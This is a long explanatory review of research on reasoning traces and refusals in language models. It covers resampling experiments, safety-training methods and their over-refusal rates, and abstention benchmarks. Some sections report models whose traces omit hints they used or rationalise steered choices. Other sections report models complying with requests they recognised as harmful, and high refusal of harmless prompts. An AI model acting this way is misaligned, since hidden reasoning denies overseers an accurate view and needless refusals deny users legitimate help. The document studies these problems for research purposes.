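The prompts with the most variation provide much stronger evidence. On the identity theft request mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces, and the researchers drew ten answers from each. The average scores were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any trace. GPT-OSS-20B showed nearly the same pattern on a request for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Two traces led to scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the other three led to refusals every time. If each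 answer were an independent coin toss, the answers within each of the five traces would all agree on only about one in a million prompts, even with just five answers per trace.

### Finding the sentence that matters

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the traces sentence by sentence to find where these outcomes are decided. They kept the first sentence, had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model could continue reasoning and reverse course, which Ri and colleagues' shortened traces did not allow. They used 32 prompts for each of two models, chosen because the outcome varied greatly between traces but hardly at all between answers that followed the same trace.

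In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared early in the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show why.

The researchers then tested opening sentences by putting them at the start of the distilled Llama model's trace and drawing 15 completions from each. For a request to write insulting comments about a classmate, an opening about what "the user is asking" gave an average compliance score of 0.00. An opening that said the model itself needed to come up with comments about a classmate gave 0.99. The second opening also leaves out the word "insulting", so the two differ in content. The two identity-theft openings described earlier are closer in meaning, and they scored 0.00 and 0.98.

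Across the six requests the researchers report, every opening that described a user or someone else asking for the material scored 0.07 or less, while openings in which the model treated the task as its own scored from 0.18 to 0.99. Perhaps mentioning a requester leads the model to think about that person, while treating the task as its own leads it to start on the task. The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model.

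### Why both results can be true

The first-token classifier compares different prompts, while resampling compares different traces for one prompt. If every trace starts with the same word, the model's internal state at that word is the same every time it receives the prompt. The classifier must then give the same prediction for all five identity-theft traces, although two end in compliance and three in refusal. It can estimate the odds of refusal for a prompt, but it can't predict which trace the model will write.

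An invented example shows how high its score could still be. Take 100 prompts, of which the model always refuses 30, always answers 30, and refuses the other 40 half the time, depending on the trace. One run of each prompt gives 50 refusals and 50 compliances on average, which makes 2,500 possible pairs of a refusal and a compliance. A classifier that knows each prompt's odds ranks 2,100 of these pairs correctly. The other 400 pairs consist of two borderline prompts, which get the same score and count as half:

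AUROC = (2,100 + 0.5 × 400)/2,500 = 0.92

This falls within the range that Ri and colleagues found, even though the trace determines the outcome for 40% of the prompts. That share may be much lower in their data. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B vary little overall, which suggests that this model treats most prompts the same way every time. But we can't infer the share from a high AUROC.

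Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during its reasoning and still reach the same decision every time, just as a student can solve a sum repeatedly and always get the same answer. A consistent outcome therefore does not prove that the model decided before reasoning.

The finding about the first 20% of the trace also fits both accounts. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the first fifth is 200 tokens, or several sentences, so an outcome that forms in the opening sentence still forms during the reasoning. The software picks tokens with some randomness, so chance can determine which opening the model writes.

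Reading part of the trace can also help to predict the answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained classifiers to predict from unfinished traces whether a small reasoning model's answer would be safe. The classifiers succeeded before the reasoning ended, but earlier predictions were less reliable.

### Early signals in other decisions

A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers have to change an early signal to test whether it affects the outcome. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this for the decision whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, rather than the decision whether to refuse. In two open models, a classifier predicted the tool decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token.

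The researchers then calculated the average difference between the internal states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's state. At the strongest settings with reasoning on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A difference calculated from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices.

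In its trace, the model often justified the altered choice. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available changed the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers altered the signal, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the right response. This shows that a trace can rationalise a choice that the reasoning didn't produce. But the researchers kept altering the model's state while it wrote the trace, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the model had computed before it began reasoning.

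How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. On exam questions that mainly required recall, they could read the final answer from the model's internal state near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable more gradually as the written reasoning progressed. Models may likewise decide early to refuse plainly harmful requests and take longer to decide on borderline ones, but the study did not test refusals.

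Other choices become stable later in the reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent's preferred action became stable about halfway through the trace, after six changes on average. When the trace also stated a choice, the preference had usually become stable hundreds of tokens before that statement. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can choose not to act, which is closer to refusing, and found that its decision formed late in the trace.

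An early signal of the outcome can also weaken during the reasoning and return by the end. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often give the right answer to an arithmetic problem from the prompt alone, became less able to do so partway through their reasoning, and committed to it only near the end. Ri and colleagues found a similar dip for refusals. The internal states that led to refusal were far from those that led to compliance at the start of the reasoning, closer in the middle, and far apart again at the end.

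### Traces that weigh both sides

The content of the trace also correlates with whether the final decision is right. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, GPT-4o-mini sorted 2,844 reasoning traces into three types. In the first, the model being tested weighed reasons for and against answering. In the second, it assessed the request briefly and treated the decision as obvious. In the third, it reasoned little or not at all about safety. The table shows how often the model made the right decision after each type of trace, and the last column gives the safety calibration that these rates imply.

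| Type of trace | Share of traces | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both sides | 61% | 81% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Brief assessment | 18% | 61% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Little or no safety reasoning | 21% | 59% | 89% | 0.48 |

The paper calls brief assessments a warning sign because the models helped with 39% of the harmful requests after making them. But they also answered almost every harmless request, so their safety calibration was only slightly lower than when their reasoning weighed both sides.

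These figures don't show that longer consideration causes better decisions. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one may write little about safety and then comply, in which case the short trace is a result of the mistake. The type of trace also depends on the model. About 85% of Qwen3 235B Thinking's traces weighed both sides, compared with 26% of o4-mini's, so comparing types of trace partly means comparing models.

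Weighing both sides worked better in some models than in others. On prompts where DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B Thinking both did so, R1 was right on 95% of harmful and 73% of harmless requests, while Qwen3 was right on 86% and 57%. Qwen3 weighed both sides in 85% of its reasoning traces, and about 79% of its errors followed these traces, so errors were if anything slightly less common after them than after the others.

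The labels have weaknesses too. Three labelling models agreed only moderately (κ = 0.48), mostly because they drew the line between brief assessment and weighing in different places. GPT-4o-mini did not see the final answers, but a trace often reveals which way the model being studied is leaning, so the labels may partly reflect the decisions whose accuracy the study set out to explain.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined four reasoning models and found that most reasoning traces stayed safe throughout. When the reasoning did become harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too. The models rarely explored a dangerous possibility in the trace and then rejected it.

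### A late drop in the signs of refusal

Another experiment seems to show that the decision is made at the very end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to recognise refusals from a model's internal state and applied it to every token of the prompt and trace. On harmful requests, the refusal score rose and then levelled off during the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the trace just before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking model, showed little or no drop.

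Yin and colleagues interpret this drop as the model suppressing an intention to refuse at the last moment. When they cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often, so the reasoning seems to contribute to the drop.

However, the classifier may detect a harmful subject instead of a coming refusal, because the refusals in its 256 training examples came from a set of harmful requests and the ordinary answers came from everyday conversations. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A high score in the middle of the trace might therefore mean only that the model represents the request as harmful, and it may still be about to answer. The scores may also be less reliable in the middle of a trace because Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on the last token of each example.

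The decision to comply may also come before the internal sign of refusal drops. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the reasoning could make compliance almost certain in the distilled Llama model, one of the two with the drop. The sign might then remain high for hundreds of tokens and fall only when the model begins its answer. There may be different points at which the outcome becomes predictable, further reasoning can no longer change it, and a particular internal signal changes.

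### What a trace can show about the cause

A readable trace may not show why the model refused. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that the prompt can affect the answer through the trace, but also directly, because the model still reads the prompt when it answers. Even if a trace contains enough information to determine the answer, the model might not have used it.

The experiments with opening sentences show that the trace affects some refusals, and that it can do so for reasons the text doesn't state. An opening such as "someone is asking me" reliably led to refusal, even though it contains no argument against helping. If the model then wrote a paragraph about the harm to victims, a reader would probably think that paragraph caused the refusal, although refusal was already close to certain.

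Traces can also omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models used the hint, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to the traces being short.

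Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on 30 mostly newer models. All of them still followed some incorrect hints, and many often failed to mention them. But the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers couldn't reproduce the figures for R1, which followed incorrect hints far less often in their test and acknowledged them more often. Part of the discrepancy may come from the judge model, since Claude Opus 4.8 classified far more of the same traces as acknowledging the hint than Claude 3 Opus did. Many of the newer models also show only a summary of their reasoning, which could omit a hint that the full trace mentioned.

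Anthropic notes that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model might be less able to hide its real reasoning on harder tasks. Refusing a request is probably more like answering an easy question, because a model can do it without working through any steps.

A trace is still useful evidence. If the model identifies a request as dangerous in its trace but helps anyway, the failure can't be explained by the model overlooking the danger. Passages that affect the outcome also usually do so in the way a reader would expect. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, 87% to 98% of the switches that significantly changed the refusal rate moved it in the direction the text suggested.

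Showing that a particular passage of reasoning caused a refusal requires an experiment. A researcher can remove or rewrite the passage, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the refusal rates with and without the change. With open models this takes only computing time, but the developers of most leading commercial models withhold the raw reasoning trace.

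## How does training decide whether reasoning makes a model refuse more or less?

A model learns how to use a reasoning trace from the traces it trains on and the answers its developers reward. Training on harmless mathematics or code can make a reasoning model comply with requests that its trace describes as harmful. Safety training can reverse this, but most methods also make the model refuse harmless requests more often, and some lower its reasoning scores.

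### Teaching a model the written policy

Developers used to teach refusals mainly through labelled examples, and the model had to infer the rules behind the labels. In December 2024, OpenAI described a different method, which it had used for o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give a model safety-related prompts, each with the part of the written safety policy that covers its subject. Record the traces and answers, and let a judge model that can read the policy discard the poor ones.
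3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The traces still cite the policy, so the model learns to recall it.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same judge scoring new answers against the policy.

Nobody has to write or label the example answers. In OpenAI's illustration, a user hides a question about avoiding the police in a simple letter-substitution code. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the question, identifies the trick, works through the policy on helping with crime and decides to refuse.

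OpenAI reports that o1 refused more jailbreak prompts built from StrongReject than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and also answered more harmless prompts. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the jailbreaks were designed against models without such training, and that new ones would target o1's reasoning.

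The harmless prompts came from XSTest, which is fairly easy. The method looks less successful on harder prompts, since o4-mini, a later model in the same series, refused 49% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench. Ri and colleagues ran four models with reasoning on and off, and only GPT-OSS-20B, the one OpenAI model among them, refused more with it on. The same kind of training might explain why, but their experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this.

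### Rewarding safe help

Deliberative alignment, as used for o1 and o3, trained the models to either comply or refuse. This works badly when the same information has both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a celebration or building explosives. When OpenAI's researchers tried two wordings of a similar request, o3 answered one in full and refused the other outright, although both asked for the same details.

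*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It keeps the fine-tuning on traces that consult a policy, but the model now learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable instructions, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to focus on whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model still refuses a user who states a clear intention to cause harm.

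The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where each response earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as useful alternatives. The table uses invented scores for one request.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
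| General guidance and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with a minor policy violation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A bare refusal gets almost as low a reward as dangerous instructions, which discourages over-refusal. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that a small violation gets a higher reward than staying within the policy if it adds enough helpfulness. The result therefore depends on how heavily the safety score penalises minor violations. The scores also cover only the prompt and the final response, not the reasoning trace.

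To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the old safety training and one with the new. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on prompts with unclear intent, slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

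Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%; the rest were ties.

The new version could have gained in helpfulness without refusing less. A bare refusal scores 1 on the scale, one with safety information scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model could gain two points on malicious prompts while refusing all of them. Both versions reasoned before answering, so the experiment compares two kinds of safety training rather than reasoning mode with standard mode.

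The new models' unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. On 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but in the controlled pair, the new model's unsafe responses were also less harmful.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) also focuses on the content of refusals. It tries to make them more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

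### Copying traces from another model

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tests whether a model can acquire good safety reasoning just by imitating the right kind of trace. It uses DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on R1's outputs through supervised fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek-V3 is the standard model from the same family as R1.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Safety calibration |
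|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 8% | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65% | 8% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 23% | 0.55 |

The distilled model wrote longer traces than R1 (an average of 4,729 characters versus 3,533), but it refused far fewer harmful requests. The paper concludes that R1's calibration came from reinforcement learning and that imitation teaches only the format of the reasoning.

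The experiment supports the point about imitation better than the point about reinforcement learning. The distilled model started from a Qwen model, and its much smaller size or different earlier training could explain the gap with R1. R1's score of 0.77 was also above its three-run average of 0.71, which would reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.14, the smallest difference the study expected to detect reliably. If this test used 100 prompts of each kind, as each main run did, the 95% interval for the 0.20 gap would run from about 0.06 to 0.34, treating the two models' results as unpaired. A cleaner test would apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model and measure the change.

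### Losing refusals to mathematics and code

Training can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when none of the new data is harmful. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on harmless mathematics or code, reasoning models complied with harmful requests even though they recognised the harm. In some reasoning traces, the models assumed that the user had a legitimate purpose, though nothing in the prompt supported this. Their internal states suggested that they then represented the request as less harmful.

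The affected models include the distilled DeepSeek models and s1.1. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that s1.1-32B refused far fewer plainly harmful requests than the related chat model. A likely reason is that every mathematics problem in the training data has an answer, so the model is trained to reach answers but never to decline.

Yong and Bach's remedy suggests that reasoning training contributes to the change. When they included a small amount of safety reasoning in the data, the models kept refusing harmful requests. In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security expert Schneier (2026) blames the human duplicity in the text from which models learn. But the models had already learned from that text before their reasoning training, so it can't explain the change by itself.

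### Six ways to restore refusals

The type of safety data matters a great deal. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared six fine-tuning methods on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

- DirectRefusal trains on refusals that follow a fixed trace, with no real reasoning.
- SafeChain trains on traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1.
- STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples in which a larger model reasons about a written policy.
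- SafeKey uses the STAR-1 examples and adds a training signal that strengthens the model's internal signs of danger.
- SafePath trains the model to begin its trace with a sentence about safety.
- ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, trains the model on its own traces.

To make its training data, ThinkSafe puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety model filters out unsafe reasoning traces and answers, and ThinkSafe removes the instruction before fine-tuning on the rest. For harmless prompts, it keeps the model's ordinary responses if they pass the same filter. Deliberative alignment similarly includes its policy text when generating training data and removes it before fine-tuning.

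All figures in the table are percentages. The harmful column shows the average rate of harmful responses across HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The harmless column shows the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, and the reasoning column shows the average score on four math and science tests.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B: harmful responses | Harmless refused | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: harmful responses | Harmless refused | Reasoning |
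|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.6 | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| SafeKey | 54.2 | 18.4 | 42.0 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 78.9 |
| SafePath | 60.2 | 4.4 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

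DirectRefusal halved harmful responses in Qwen3-0.6B, but it made the model refuse 83.6% of the harmless prompts. If every response that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, the model's safety calibration fell from 0.32 to −0.14. The paper's own safety average still improved slightly, because it gives equal weight to each of four rates, three for harmful responses and one for over-refusal.

Imitating a larger model's reasoning can be an unreliable way to teach refusals. Training on SafeChain, which consists of R1's traces, raised the share of StrongReject prompts to which Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses from 4.5% to 39.0%. Training on STAR-1, whose traces also come from a larger model but apply a policy, reduced it to 1.3%. So imitation can teach refusals if the traces contain the right reasoning.

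The effect on reasoning depends on the model. Every method lowered Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average, by 0.7 to 5.1 points, and raised Qwen3-8B's. However, nearly all of ThinkSafe's 2.3-point gain on Qwen3-8B came from one science test on which the model had scored unusually low before training. Every method also lowered the reasoning average of the distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. STAR-1 cut that model's harmful responses the most, from 52.0% to 14.1%, but reduced its reasoning average from 67.7 to 64.5 and raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 12.0%. ThinkSafe cut harmful responses only to 24.9%, but kept the reasoning average at 67.6 and over-refusal at 1.6%.

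### Why a model's own traces do less damage

Lee and colleagues explain the smaller loss of reasoning with a formula. Let p be the model's original distribution of responses to a prompt, α the chance that one of its responses passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any training distribution r made only of passing responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable change from removing unsafe responses. The second is zero if the training data is the model's own passing responses, and positive if the data comes from another model whose responses follow a different distribution. An experiment with two models of similar size fits the theory: Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on safety data from a distilled DeepSeek model. However, a smaller change to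 the distribution doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

Based on the formula, an even simpler method would be to sample responses without any instruction and keep the safe ones. Lee and colleagues tried this, using a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. If each response is safe with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 77% for a prompt the model handles safely 95% of the time but only 3% for one it handles safely half the time. The training data therefore consisted mostly of prompts that needed no correction, and Qwen3-8B's safety average worsened from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is better). ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%. ThinkSafe's instruction moves the data slightly away from the model's own distribution but produces usable refusals for the difficult prompts.

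The researchers also tested whether the refusals need traces by deleting them from the refusals in ThinkSafe's data and keeping those for harmless prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, the safety average worsened from 19.1% to 33.7% and the reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the traces, though its reasoning also got worse. Zhao and colleagues found that skipping the trace when answering can make distilled models refuse more, but leaving traces out of the safety training had the opposite effect on most of these distilled models.

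Another comparison weakens the case that reinforcement learning is what makes safety reasoning work. Qwen3-0.6B had a safety average of 37.0% with reinforcement learning and 29.7% with ThinkSafe, which uses only supervised fine-tuning (lower is safer). Reinforcement learning kept reasoning scores slightly higher, at 45.7 compared with 44.0, but took 21.3 hours instead of about 3. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can sometimes teach refusals better than reinforcement learning. It doesn't contradict R1's lead over the distilled model, because R1 is far larger and had a different reward.

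### Settling the question before the trace

Since distilled models often refuse more when they don't write a reasoning trace, another option is to train them to decide whether to refuse before they write one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their version PreSafe in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They first record which requests are refused by a safer model, such as the same model with reasoning off, and then train a small classifier to predict those refusals from the request alone.

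The reasoning model then trains on two tasks at once. The first is to refuse harmful requests directly and reason about harmless ones. The second is to represent each request so that a simple formula, applied to the model's internal state before it starts reasoning, gives the probability of refusal that the classifier assigns. After training, the developers discard the classifier and the formula.

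The table gives refusal rates for three of the six models, before and after PreSafe. The harmful requests come from StrongReject and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.0% → 94.6% | 4.0% → 11.4% | 0.30 → 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.1% → 92.9% | 4.4% → 7.0% | 0.43 → 0.86 |
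| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% → 95.5% | 11.8% → 10.8% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

The training on internal states seems to matter most for disguised requests. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 53.6% of WildJailbreak prompts without it, compared with 18.8% when trained with the full method. Chen and colleagues also tested the reasoning of two distilled models and found that their mathematics and science scores were close to those of the original models, with slight gains on some tests. R2D, an earlier safety method, lowered the same models' scores and made the six models refuse 37% to 72% of the harmless instructions.

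PreSafe's over-refusal rates are hard to interpret. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B reportedly refused 11.8% of ordinary instructions, but Lee and colleagues found that it refused only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound dangerous. Perhaps the judge model counted other failures to answer as refusals. Ordinary instructions are also a weak test of this method, because any over-refusal it causes should appear on harmless requests that sound alarming. A model that refuses before it reasons can't use its reasoning to work out that such a request is innocent.

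### The same defences on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues tested six training methods on their difficult prompts, and over-refusal rose in 21 of 24 combinations of method and model. Three of the methods also appear in Lee and colleagues' comparison. The other three are R1-ACT, which trains on traces that include an explicit check for harm; RAPO, which favours traces whose amount of safety analysis matches the risk; and STAIR, which combines structured safety reasoning with repeated training on preferred responses.

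| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful refused | Harmless refused | Calibration | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful refused | Harmless refused | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.07 | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.29 |
| STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.14 | 28.3% | 14.8% | 0.14 |
| SafeKey | 43.7% | 28.0% | 0.16 | 29.0% | 19.4% | 0.10 |
| R1-ACT | 43.0% | 37.8% | 0.05 | 45.4% | 46.7% | −0.01 |
| ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.25 | 81.2% | 52.3% | 0.29 |
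| RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.30 | 56.0% | 67.5% | −0.12 |
| STAIR | 46.2% | 45.3% | 0.01 | 73.6% | 68.6% | 0.05 |

After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B refused 44.6% of these harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% of the XSTest prompts in Lee and colleagues' own test. Most of the difference is probably because XSTest is much easier. A low over-refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer harmless questions from a security researcher or a toxicologist.

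Ri and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly make models refuse more, without improving the trade-off between the two errors. That is too pessimistic for Qwen3-8B if both errors count equally. RAPO raised its refusals by 52 points on harmful requests and 29 points on harmless ones, which lifted safety calibration from 0.07 to 0.30. The conclusion holds for GPT-OSS-20B, because no method noticeably improved its calibration. STAR-1 and SafeKey made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests far less often, perhaps because training on their reasoning traces weakened the caution it already had.

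STAR-1, SafeKey and ThinkSafe are the three methods in both comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues' average reasoning scores for them are within half a point of one another, which gives little reason to prefer one. But over-refusal on the harder prompts ranges from 28.0% to 45.5%.

Training also did not make the traces more deliberative. In Ri and colleagues' analysis, methods that use a model's own traces, such as ThinkSafe, reduced the number of switches between refusing and complying, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use another model's traces, also reduced the total but largely preserved the switches that affected the answer. Defences that insert safety reminders while the model reasons reduced switching even more in some models. In Phi-4-Reasoning, one such defence removed up to 95% of the switches, and over-refusal rose from 38.5% to about 70%.

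## Does reasoning help a model decline questions it cannot answer?

Reasoning usually doesn't help a model abstain, which means declining to answer because the question has no answer or the model doesn't know it. When a model has to answer from memory, turning reasoning on tends to make it abstain less often, even if it also gets more answers right. Abstaining is different from refusing a harmful request, which a model may do even when it knows the answer.

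| Reason to decline | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I get into my neighbour's bank account? | Refuse |
| No known answer | Who will win the men's football World Cup in 2062? | Explain that nobody knows |
| Missing information | How long will my drive home take? | Ask for the start and destination |
| False premise | Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes? | Point out that he won one |
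| Beyond the model's knowledge | What did my local bakery charge for bread today? | Say that it doesn't know |

### Unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern recent events, don't make clear what the user wants or leave out necessary facts. One such question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers also made new questions by deleting everything before the final question from mathematics and science problems.

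A judge model classifies each final answer as an abstention or not. Abstentions include expressing uncertainty, asking for details or answering only part of the question. The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

Two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were fine-tuned from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models are strongest. They often made up facts missing from the questions, and they expressed doubt more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers.

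These comparisons combine the effects of training and of the reasoning trace. To test the trace separately, Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. More reasoning improved accuracy on answerable problems, but abstention stayed level on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Even the shortest limit allowed several paragraphs of reasoning, so the test didn't cover answers given without any.

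### Prompts that need only a short answer

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts for which a brief response is best. Fifty are unanswerable. The rest cite documents that don't exist, contain faulty mathematics, are needlessly repetitive, or surround a simple question with irrelevant material. The table gives the share of prompts that each model handled correctly within 1,000 tokens. For the last column, the prompt also included instructions on how to behave, such as declining if a question had no answer.

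| Model | All prompts | Unanswerable | Unanswerable, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 59% | 42% | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 40% | 12% | 82% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21% | 6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The 1,000-token limit probably explains many of the lowest scores, because a reasoning model can reach it before answering. With instructions and no limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average. Without instructions, reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Instructions cut this to between 2 and 20 times.

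In one prompt, a recipe splits the remaining 80 ml of milk equally between frosting and glaze, but the frosting uses 70 ml. A distilled DeepSeek model identified the contradiction early but wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. When instructed to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

The researchers developed the prompts partly by looking for ones that made reasoning models fail or write too much. The benchmark therefore shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary use. Changing the reasoning effort made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B handled 14% of the unanswerable prompts correctly at low effort, 16% at medium and 12% at high.

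### The same model with reasoning on and off

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) ran the most direct test in *DeclineCraft*. They wrote 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable questions cover features that the game's wiki first described after March 2025, which a model should not know about. Thirteen of the models they tested could run with reasoning on or off.

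When these models answered from memory, reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of the thirteen and raised it in none. Across all thirteen, the rate fell by an average of 14 percentage points. The researchers then repeated the test with five passages from an older copy of the wiki in the prompt. The table shows how often five of the models correctly abstained, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

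| Model | From memory | With wiki passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% → 6.7% | 87.7% → 73.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% → 6.7% | 83.3% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% → 22.2% | 35.0% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% → 11.4% | 44.7% → 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 0.5% | 36.0% → 15.6% |

The passages raised the average abstention rate across all models and settings from 17.1% to 56.4%, far more than reasoning lowered it. With the passages, reasoning helped most Qwen3 models but made the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models worse. Perhaps some models use their reasoning to check whether the passages contain the answer, while others use it to build an answer from related facts.

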